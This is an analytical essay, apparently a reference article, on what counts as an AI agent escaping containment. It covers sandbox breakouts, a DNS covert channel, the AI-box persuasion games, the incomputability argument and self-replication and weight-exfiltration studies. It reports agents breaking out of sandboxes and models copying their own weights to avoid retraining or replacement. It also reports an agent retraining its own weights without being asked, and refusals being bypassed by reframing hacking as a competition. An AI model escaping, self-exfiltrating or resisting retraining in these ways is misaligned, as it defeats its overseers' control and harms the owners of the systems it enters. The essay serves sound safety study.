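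OpenAI has an interest in stressing the unknown flaws, and they don't excuse everything. The message board incident in May involved no flaw, and on 19 July the agents broke out of a container with the help of a publicly known Linux flaw. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI for leaving this flaw unpatched for weeks and for rebuilding Artifactory in early July with little more than a "band-aid". Matthew Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and doesn't sell sandboxes.

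Language models can also identify and exploit known weaknesses. SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark, showed this by putting agents in containers with deliberately planted weaknesses.

The man from Coder therefore seems to be right about the engineering. If the only way out of a sandbox is a complicated program with its own internet connection, somebody will eventually find a flaw in that program, and the designer can foresee this without knowing which flaw it will be. "Escape" may still be the right word. A parrot that pushes open an unlatched cage has escaped, even though its keeper deserves more of the blame, and the same applies to an agent that gets out of a weak sandbox. Getting through a misconfigured firewall takes much less skill than finding several unknown flaws and combining them, and readers can't tell which happened from a report that says only "escaped".

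### Borderline cases

The definition is easy to apply when an agent breaks out of its sandbox and ends up on someone else's server, but harder to apply when the sandbox has an authorised connection to outside systems, or when the agent itself does nothing outside the sandbox.

At the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, agents had internet access enabled in 122 runs. If the testers intended this, opening a web page was not an escape, because the agents were allowed to read it. If an agent then used the connection to log into a stranger's account, it would gain access that nobody intended. The sandbox would still have worked as designed, because it was never meant to distinguish between websites. This would be an intrusion without a sandbox escape, though it would be just as bad for the account's owner.

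If the connection was on by mistake, as in the Anthropic runs mentioned earlier, going online would count as an escape because it crosses the limit the testers intended. So the same command, on the same machine with the same settings, can be an escape in one test and ordinary browsing in another.

Permission to go online also does not determine what agents may do together there. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, citing an incident report by the institute. If testers want each agent to work alone, agents that share a message board exceed that limit even if all of them have full access to the web.

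In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the agent that got online sent queries to another company's chatbot, and OpenAI has not reported that it did anything else. Green writes that it sent them through DNS, the internet's directory service, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Computers use DNS constantly, so administrators often leave access to it open, and a program can put a message in a lookup. Lampson would have recognised this use of a channel for something other than its intended purpose.

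The agent sent only a few questions out of its sandbox, one of them about the capital of France, but it received answers, so it could read from a system that OpenAI had meant to put out of its reach. That is enough for a sandbox escape, even if it did almost no harm. Green reports that OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model in response. The pause seems much less excessive if one considers what else could have gone through the same gap, and not only what the agent asked.

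If the lookups had gone out and nothing had come back, data would have left the sandbox, but the agent could not have read or changed anything outside. Strictly speaking, the data would have escaped while the agent's reach stayed the same, as with the tax program that passes a customer's accounts to the program's owner. Anyone who keeps secrets in a sandbox has at least as much reason to worry about this kind of leak as about an agent that can browse.

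**A trusted program acts for the agent.** An agent can also stay in its sandbox while a program outside acts on what it wrote, as with the settings file in Cursor. Much of what happened at OpenAI also worked this way. For example, an agent's code stayed in the sandbox and sent a request to Artifactory, a service the agent had permission to contact, and Artifactory fetched a web page for it.

If escape is defined by what the agent can reach, these cases are escapes, even though the agent acted through a trusted program. It could read pages or cause commands to run that its developer had meant to put off limits. A definition based on where the agent's code runs would miss these cases or have to classify them as something else.

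The test should not treat every program that helps an agent as a sign of escape, though. OpenAI provided Artifactory to fetch software packages from the internet for agents, so fetching them extended the agents' reach only as far as OpenAI intended. The escape began when an agent could make Artifactory fetch any page the agent named, although the two kinds of request look much alike from the outside.

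The answer changes again if the agent acts through a person instead of a program, as when a programmer pastes a model's code into a live system. The agent could not make the programmer do this the way it could make Artifactory fetch a page, because the programmer could have refused. How much protection this provides depends on what the model wrote and how carefully the programmer reads it.

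## When only text gets out: the AI-box argument

In all the incidents described so far, agents got out through software, without having to persuade anyone. In an older thought experiment, the software has no flaws. A very capable AI runs on a machine with no network connection and can only exchange text with one person, the gatekeeper, who is able to connect it to the outside world. Critics of this arrangement, known as an AI box, think the AI would persuade the gatekeeper to let it out.

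### Yudkowsky's role-plays

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued with people who were sure that nothing an AI typed could persuade them to let it out of containment. No such AI existed, so he offered to play the part himself. He and a doubter would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and if the doubter had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them a small sum.

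He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had played three more games for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. After the second game he drew up rules for anyone who wanted to try:

- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, but may promise or threaten anything within the story.
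- The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can be as stubborn or illogical as they like.
- The AI player decides how any test in the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can hand one over, and it works.
- Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

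Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss.

Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because anyone who read one could say they wouldn't have been persuaded. He is probably right, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking anything else about the games. A gatekeeper might have given in because a reported win would make people take AI risk more seriously, a motive the gatekeeper of a real AI would not have. Yudkowsky says he offered no real-world considerations in his first two games, but outsiders have only the players' word for this.

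If the reports are honest, a few people who felt certain they could not be persuaded were wrong. The games don't show how often a gatekeeper would give in, because few were played and winners have more reason to write about them. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

Escape is also harder in the game than in the real situation in some ways and easier in others. The person playing the AI is far less capable than the imagined AI and has only a few hours. But the gatekeeper in the game has little to lose, can't consult a colleague and has to accept that the cancer cure works. A real gatekeeper could log off and have the cure tested.

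### Chalmers's argument against a leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion by argument. In a talk summarised in *the leakproof singularity* (2009), and in an article the following year, he considered developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. ("Singularity" here means a runaway process in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs.) Researchers would watch the simulation and decide whether its inhabitants were safe to let out. Chalmers thought this worth approximating but impossible to achieve in full, for the following reasons:

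1. An AI that is useful or interesting to people must affect them somehow, if only because they observe it.
2. When they observe it, information passes out of the simulated world. A simulation that let out no information at all would be pointless.
3. Its creators will presumably have some way of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection, because many of the benefits depend on access.
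4. An AI far more intelligent than any human, with some knowledge of human psychology, could work out what to communicate so that people would grant this access. It might tell them about the diseases it could cure.
5. Therefore, if such an AI is in communication with people and wants to leave, it will.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but they show only that information gets out. The conclusion that the AI itself gets out depends on step 4, which is a claim about human psychology. Chalmers makes this claim about systems that are roughly as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice. It may be true, but it can't be tested yet because no such system exists. Chalmers is more hopeful about earlier systems, which he thinks people could observe for some time without losing control.

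He also saw that keeping the AI in is not enough, because it could learn how to influence people from whatever information reaches it. Ideally, it would know nothing about humans. A language model already knows about humans before it is confined, because it is trained on their writing.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was unconvinced. In a commentary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, he asked why people wouldn't just unplug the machines, and how a virtual intelligence could "leak" into our world at all. Unplugging would work if somebody chose to do it, but Chalmers worries that the AI would persuade them not to. Pigliucci is right to ask about the leak, because only information gets out at first, and anything more requires a person to act on it.

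### Machines that only answer questions

There are many possible arrangements between a box that leaks nothing and an AI with internet access. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined one of them, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions.

In the strictest version, the oracle can only say yes or no. Each answer carries one bit of information, so twenty answers allow about a million sequences (2<sup>20</sup>), far too little information to encode a speech. Lampson's strict format for bills used the same principle to limit how much a program could leak. Bostrom has also suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree.

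A tightly sealed AI like the oracle could still be useful, because even a very short answer can be valuable. The design is less reassuring about safety, because limiting the number of bits limits what the oracle can express but not what people do with the answer. A false "yes" to "Is this drug safe?" might lead a million people to take it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design, and they did not claim to have solved the problem. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference page, they discussed the possibility that the oracle would manipulate its users. An oracle also couldn't do most of the work that companies now build agents to do.

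### How far text moves people

Researchers can test whether present models persuade better than people do, though nobody can test whether a vastly superhuman AI could talk its way out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They released the results in June and added a follow-up survey in September.

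In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The figures below are changes relative to that group.

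| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters had good reason to try hard. They included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

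The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

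In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation.

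These results support the premise that text can persuade people, and show that text from an AI can persuade them more than text from experts. But persuading a gatekeeper would be much harder. The participants had no duty to resist and lost at most a pound by giving in. A gatekeeper would know that the request came from the AI, might have strict orders to refuse, and could lose their job or cause a disaster by agreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions.

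However, 48% of the participants who had opposed a proposal at the start supported it after talking to the AI, so its influence wasn't limited to people who were undecided. A gatekeeper might also talk to an AI every day for months, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a larger effect.

The effect of the speed limit may be the most useful finding for someone designing a box. Short, slow messages made the AI less persuasive, which supports the idea behind the oracle. But they didn't make it harmless, since it still did as well as coached champion debaters.

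### Whether a persuasive answer is an escape

Under the working definition, an escape requires an unauthorised passage. An answer shown on the gatekeeper's screen has left through an authorised channel, so it has not escaped, however persuasive it is. It may still cause an escape, depending on what the gatekeeper does next.

If the AI persuades the gatekeeper to connect it to the internet, it can reach more systems, though its weights may stay where they are. Whether this is an escape depends on whether the gatekeeper has the authority to allow it. Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper both the right and the physical ability to let the AI out, so a win for the AI in the AI-box game is strictly a release. Yudkowsky also mentions a night janitor with a cellphone, whom a real AI might persuade instead. The janitor has no authority to release the AI, so that would be an escape with help. It would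 also be an escape with help if an engineer opened the box alone when company rules require three signatures.

Deception complicates this. If a prisoner gets the governor to sign his release with a forged court order, most people would say he had escaped. It seems right to treat an AI's release the same way if the AI obtained it by lying about something that mattered to the decision. If the AI gave true reasons and the gatekeeper judged them badly, the release was genuine but foolish. Some cases will fall in between, such as when the AI makes 37 claims and a few are false.

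In another version, the gatekeeper keeps the box shut but carries out a plan the AI has suggested. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his keepers and comes up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. If the plan includes a program that secretly gives the AI a connection, the gatekeeper has unknowingly helped it escape, because its reach has grown without anyone's permission. A plan for a chemical process that poisons a town may do enormous harm, but the AI hasn't escaped, because it still can't read or change anything it couldn't before.

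Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine, or allows "input-only" internet access that in fact lets the AI send requests to any website. He excluded such tricks because he wanted to test whether a gatekeeper would decide to let the AI go. In a real system, the internet access would matter a great deal. It closely resembles the way OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to fetch outside pages.

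Finally, the gatekeeper may just learn something, such as that a certain bridge is unsafe. Chalmers would count this as leakage, and he is right that information has got out. But the keepers built the text channel to learn things, and the AI has gained no access. If they had instead allowed only yes-or-no answers, and the AI had spelled out a message by varying the delay before each one, data would have escaped through a covert channel, even if the gatekeeper never acted on the message.

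If an AI escaped whenever it changed its keeper's mind, every useful answer would be an escape, because people consult an AI in order to be influenced by its answers. Drawing the boundary around the AI's influence therefore requires them to say beforehand which influence they mean to prevent.

Risk analysts sometimes set a much higher threshold for containment failure. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines it as an AI gaining enough advantage over humanity to dominate the world. By that standard, an AI could leave its box, move freely across the internet and still be contained. This definition may suit a model of global catastrophes, but it would not help people whose servers the AI had entered.

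### The proof that containment is incomputable

Unlike Chalmers's argument, which depends on psychology, a better-known claim that AI can't be contained rests on mathematics. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that "total containment" of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle.

The proof uses the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can take any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly which it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues, who had set out their proof in a 2016 preprint, showed that a perfect test for harmful programs would provide such a procedure:

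1. Suppose there is a test, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly determines whether running any program *R* on any input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with input *I*. It only calculates, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* harms people if and only if *T* finishes. So *Harm*(*HaltHarm*, (*T*, *I*)) is true exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
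5. The test would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, the test can't exist.

Computer scientists would call this a reduction of the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible test for harm, so they conclude that no program can contain a superintelligence in this sense.

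The result concerns a single test that works for all programs. People can often still establish that a particular program is safe. For instance, no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password, but programmers can easily write a program that does. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but even he accepts that a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe can be checked and is entirely safe.

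Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program for uses such as train scheduling, but say that this won't help with a superintelligence, which would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. That makes it much harder to check, but not necessarily impossible. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory, and its owner can still predict a good deal about what it will do.

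Their definition of containment is also very strict, requiring a control strategy that blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless. A machine with no connections at all might never harm anyone, but it wouldn't meet the definition because it also blocks harmless actions. A designer can avoid the theorem by blocking any action that the available checks can't show to be harmless and accepting the loss of some useful ones, much as Lampson's customer could.

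The proof also doesn't imply that any given system will get out. It doesn't provide a way through a firewall or an argument that would persuade a gatekeeper. *HaltHarm* is dangerous because its programmer included a harmful action and nothing prevents the program from carrying it out. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle this.

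The published paper attracted a lot of press attention, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered with its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The centre's researchers take such dangers seriously, but they argued that the proof does not rule out practical work on making future AI systems safe.

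## When the model's files get out: copying, theft and leaks

In the AI-box argument, an AI that wins its release simply leaves. The nearest equivalent for a present-day language model is a copy of its weights running on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Switching off the developer's own machines, as OpenAI did in September, would not stop that copy. The copy works equally well whether an agent sent it, a thief took it, an employee leaked it through carelessness or the company published it.

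### What a model needs in order to run elsewhere

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, starts from four things an agent would need to replicate by itself on the internet. It would have to obtain its weights, set itself up on new machines, get the money or computing power to run there, and keep its access while avoiding human control. A thief would have to do much the same things to use a stolen model.

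To copy a commercial model, an agent that has escaped its sandbox still has to break into wherever the company stores the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that skilled outside attackers have already done this and can read the weights unencrypted. They still have to send the file out over the server's network, and its size makes this harder than stealing customer records. They also probably couldn't use half a set of weights, whereas half a customer list would still be useful.

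The transfer time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), about as many as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025. If each parameter takes up one byte, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 9.7 days at 10 megabits per second.

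The table adds two smaller open models. The middle model's file size comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The other two sizes assume one byte per parameter.

| Parameters | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | 80-gigabyte accelerators |
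|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 6 hours | 1 |
| 122 billion | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 2 |
| 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | 14 |

The last column gives the minimum number of accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, that can hold the weights. Running the model may take more, because it also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Engineers can get by with fewer accelerators if they store each weight less precisely, in perhaps half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The largest model would then fit on seven, and transferring it would take a little over an hour at the higher speed.

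Then someone has to keep the hardware running. Air and colleagues estimate that two suitable accelerators together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. At that rate, fourteen would cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 a month. An agent would have to find the money, or use machines whose owners don't notice the extra load.

The transfer may also be noticed. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who thinks sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each newly hacked machine would be extremely easy to notice. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

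Both can be right, depending on which machine is sending the data. A terabyte moving between two research clusters is ordinary, but a server that only answers customers would have to send about 200 million 5-kilobyte answers to reach the same total. Lampson's advice to limit the rate of a leak that can't be stopped is useful here. A server limited to 10 megabits per second would take over nine days to send out a trillion-parameter model, which gives the company time to notice.

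### Tests of the separate skills

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, each covering a small part of self-replication. In one, the agent has to sign up for an account with a cloud provider. In another, it has to copy weights to a second server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it has to produce a fake selfie and a matching fake identity card to pass the kind of check a bank makes on new customers. The agents work in a sandbox, mostly with imitations of the outside services.

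The AI Security Institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. This scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and had trouble getting past realistic protection around the weights and setting up copies that would last.

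The institute claims only that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate on its own. A model that can do each of them might still fail to do them in sequence. If each of four stages independently succeeded half the time, all four would succeed in one run out of sixteen. An agent could try again after a failure, unless the failure had set off an alarm. The scores may also be too low, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or claimed to have finished a task without doing anything.

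The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks how often models succeed at what it calls simplified self-replication. The success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The institute still thought real-world replication unlikely at the time, because the models had improved only in controlled and simplified settings. The 60% figure applies only to those settings, and nobody has measured how often a model would succeed in a real escape attempt.

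### Copies on the researchers' own machines

Other researchers have tested the whole sequence. The best-known early study is *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, a harness and access to a computer. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate working copy of itself 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. In another version of the test, the model was to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. The main caveat, as BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* notes, is that the models were following orders.

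This was replication, because it left two copies of the model running instead of one, but it wasn't an escape. The researchers had asked for the copy, it stayed on equipment they controlled, and nobody was trying to contain the file. Meta and Alibaba had already published the weights, so the copy didn't put the model anywhere they had meant to keep it out of. The study does show that the models could do the technical work of starting a second copy, including fixing missing files and software conflicts.

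*SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, counts copying to the same machine or a neighbouring one as self-replication, but treats copying to a neighbouring machine as much harder and more relevant to risk. This seems a sensible use of "replication", which refers to the number of copies. Whether a model has escaped depends on where the copies are and who allowed them.

The Palisade study went further, because its agents had to break into the machine that would receive the copy. A typical successful run went as follows:

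1. The agent examined a website on the target machine and found the weakness that the researchers had put there.
2. It used the weakness to obtain a username and password, and logged in.
3. It checked whether the target had enough disk space and suitable accelerators.
4. It copied the weights and the harness across and installed the software needed to run them.
5. It sent the new copy a test question and got an answer.

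Air and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the copy answered. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 7%.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help.

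Breaking in was easier than getting a copy working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got a copy working in 29 of 36. However, each target had a single simple weakness, no other defences and a stored password that real websites rarely expose. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack and supplied that machine with accelerators. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines on the open internet that have both the right hardware and a usable flaw.

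In a later Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on hardware that is much easier to find, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 (a much larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and stronger models completed the whole sequence.

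According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the researchers had removed some security measures for these tests and didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. The "months away" estimate extrapolates from the past rate of improvement in small models, which would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if that rate held. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but wrong to treat it as a prediction.

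### Whether it has happened outside a test

By October 2026, no company or outside investigator had publicly reported a real case of self-exfiltration. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had seen malware copy itself with its own language model outside a laboratory. Accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face describe stolen credentials and data but no stolen weights. Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems, but Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that they seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

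Models have tried to copy their own weights in staged experiments. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to do so in 35 to 80% of trials, after further training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a control condition, it tried in 0.5% of trials. They cite another study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a different model would replace them. The researchers had made the copying look easy, and no real weights left any company. These experiments are evidence about what models do when they find such an opportunity, but not about whether a model could create one.

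The lack of reported cases doesn't prove that there have been none, because usually only the company would have the logs, and it might not check them for months. Still, it would be odd for the first case to involve guarded weights, since public ones are much easier to obtain. In the Palisade tests, some agents had the target download the file from Hugging Face instead of sending it across, though nobody had suggested this. The first real case may well be an agent doing the same on a stranger's hacked server. That would be autonomous replication without exfiltration, because the developer had put no barrier around the file.

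### What "itself" refers to

When a model's file gets out, the original normally stays in place, undamaged, so the event differs from a prisoner's escape, which leaves the cell empty. It is therefore not obvious what people mean when they say that a model copied "itself" or got "itself" out.

If they mean the weights, "copying" is the exact word, because it produces a second file identical to the first. If nobody authorised the copy, it has crossed the boundary and, by the working definition, escaped, in the way that confidential data escaped from Lampson's tax program. But the original is still on the developer's servers, and deleting it would not bring the copy back.

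They might instead mean the instance that wrote the commands. That instance usually keeps running on the developer's machines until its task is over, while a new instance starts from the copied weights somewhere else. The agent could also send all the text it had worked through so far, which is a tiny file compared with the weights, and the new instance could carry on from the same point. If the first instance then stopped, it would be fair to say that it had moved, because a computer also moves a file between disks by copying it and deleting the original. If the first instance kept going, both would continue the same text, but their continuations would probably soon differ because models normally choose their words partly at random.

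Air and colleagues define a replica more fully, as the weights, harness and prompt together, so that it can take up the same task as the original. By this standard, the Qwen models replicated themselves, but Opus 4.6, despite its 81% success rate, did not. It had no access to its own weights, which were at Anthropic, so the researchers had it install Qwen's instead. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. Both models showed a worrying ability to set up another model on a hacked machine, which is different from replicating themselves.

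An agent could also copy itself without copying the model's weights. Many personal assistants built on commercial models keep their instructions and their notes about the user in a few text files, and their harness is free to download. Such an agent could copy its text files to a rented server and connect them to the same commercial model. This would create a second agent that behaves much like the first, and the user might call it the same assistant. But the model itself would not have escaped, because it would still be running on the developer's servers, and the developer could stop the second agent by closing an account.

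Something like the reverse happened in experiments by the security firm Irregular. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent assigned routine maintenance on an application. The agent and the application ran on the same open model. Without being told to, the agent trained a changed version of the model's weights and replaced the old version with it, so future instances of the agent would run on the new weights. Nothing left the system, but if a model is its weights, the later instances belong to a different model, even though the harness and the job were the same.

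"Escape" seems to fit best when a complete working system (weights, harness and enough hardware) is running without permission where the developer can't stop it. It doesn't matter much that the original stays behind, since a garden plant can also escape by spreading its seed. If the file is only stored on a stranger's disk, "a copy got out" is more exact, and readers will want to know who copied it.

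### When people move the file

Most of the weights outside their developers' control are there because people put them there. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove the ones people had already downloaded. By mid-March, programmers were running the smallest version on an ordinary laptop.

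The model took no action to get out, so "leaked" is a better word than "escaped". That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted the licence. People outside Meta again had the model's files on their laptops, but this was a release rather than a leak because Meta had given permission.

After an open release, the developer has no boundary left around the weights, but other people may still have boundaries around the copies they run. If a company runs an open model as an agent in its own sandbox and the agent gets out, the company's system administrators would be right to call that a sandbox escape, even though anyone can download the model.

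Theft is the case that security specialists have studied most. A 2024 study on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them, including stolen passwords, software flaws, tampering with the supply chain, physical break-ins, and bribing or threatening employees. The study also proposes five levels of security, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These attacks can succeed even if the model has no abilities of its own.

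Agents complicate this slightly. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page that lead an agent inside an AI company to send the weights to the outsider's server. Although the agent did the copying, this looks like theft because the outsider planned it and ended up with the file. The term "self-exfiltration" should probably be kept for cases in which no one outside the company arranged the transfer. Most experiments so far have been drills, in which a tester inside the company asks for the transfer.

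People can also obtain something close to a model without getting its file. In distillation, they collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The answers leave through permitted use of the model, while the weights stay on the server. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* explicitly excludes distillation from its definition of weight theft. The imitation may be good enough to cost the developer money, but it is a new file with different weights.

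### Leaked weights and leaked program code

"Leaked AI" can also refer to something that contains no weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in a package on a public website. The company blamed human error. Other people copied the code before Anthropic could withdraw it, and programmers spent days examining it. The code was a harness. Programmers could study how Anthropic had built it or connect it to another model, but they could still run Claude with it only by sending requests to Anthropic's servers.

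Leaked weights give people a model they can run without the developer, but not necessarily the harness that made it a useful agent. Writing a simple harness is much less work than training a large model, so a leak of the weights is normally more serious than a leak of the harness.

Leaked weights behave like leaked program code in several respects. Every copy is as good as the original, and nobody can recall the copies. The file plays no active part in the leak, and the damage may come much later from people who had nothing to do with it. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts attributed to the US National Security Agency. About a month later, someone used one of them in WannaCry, a program that spread to computers in some 150 countries.

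The comparison works less well for hardware. WannaCry could run on almost any Windows computer that lacked a certain update. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least seven to fourteen accelerators, each of which costs more than most cars, so a copy on a home computer would be almost useless. This makes a leak of a large model less dangerous than a leak of a small hacking tool, at least for a while. The difference is already disappearing for small models. LLaMA ran on laptops, and in Anthropic's tests models ran on TV boxes, though very slowly.

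A model file also differs from ordinary malware in what it can do once someone runs it. WannaCry did a great deal without further help from its makers, but it could only use the method of attack they had built into it, and an update that closed that one flaw stopped it from getting in. A model connected to tools can write new commands for a system that its users have never seen. Zhou and Freeman mention this as an advantage over ordinary malware. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory worm that uses an open model in this way to devise a separate attack for each machine, so defenders can't rely on one update to stop it.

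A company that leaks program code can repair some of the damage by changing its passwords and rewriting the parts that attackers might exploit. If it leaks a model's weights, it can improve its own copy but not the others. Leaked copies also lack many of the company's safeguards, because filters, usage limits and account bans run on its servers. The weights do retain the refusals learned in training, but whoever has the file can remove them with more training. In the Palisade tests, this retraining was often unnecessary. The Qwen models frequently refused to hack a server, calling it "unauthorized access", but the researchers could get past this by describing the job as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation.

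## Whether escape requires an agent that means to get out

A model that refuses to hack a server until someone describes the job as a competition seems, from the outside, to respond to reasons. Many people would still deny that it wants anything, and some would add that a thing without wants can't escape. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To escape is to try to get out, and succeed.
2. Trying requires a goal (being outside) and beliefs about how to reach it.
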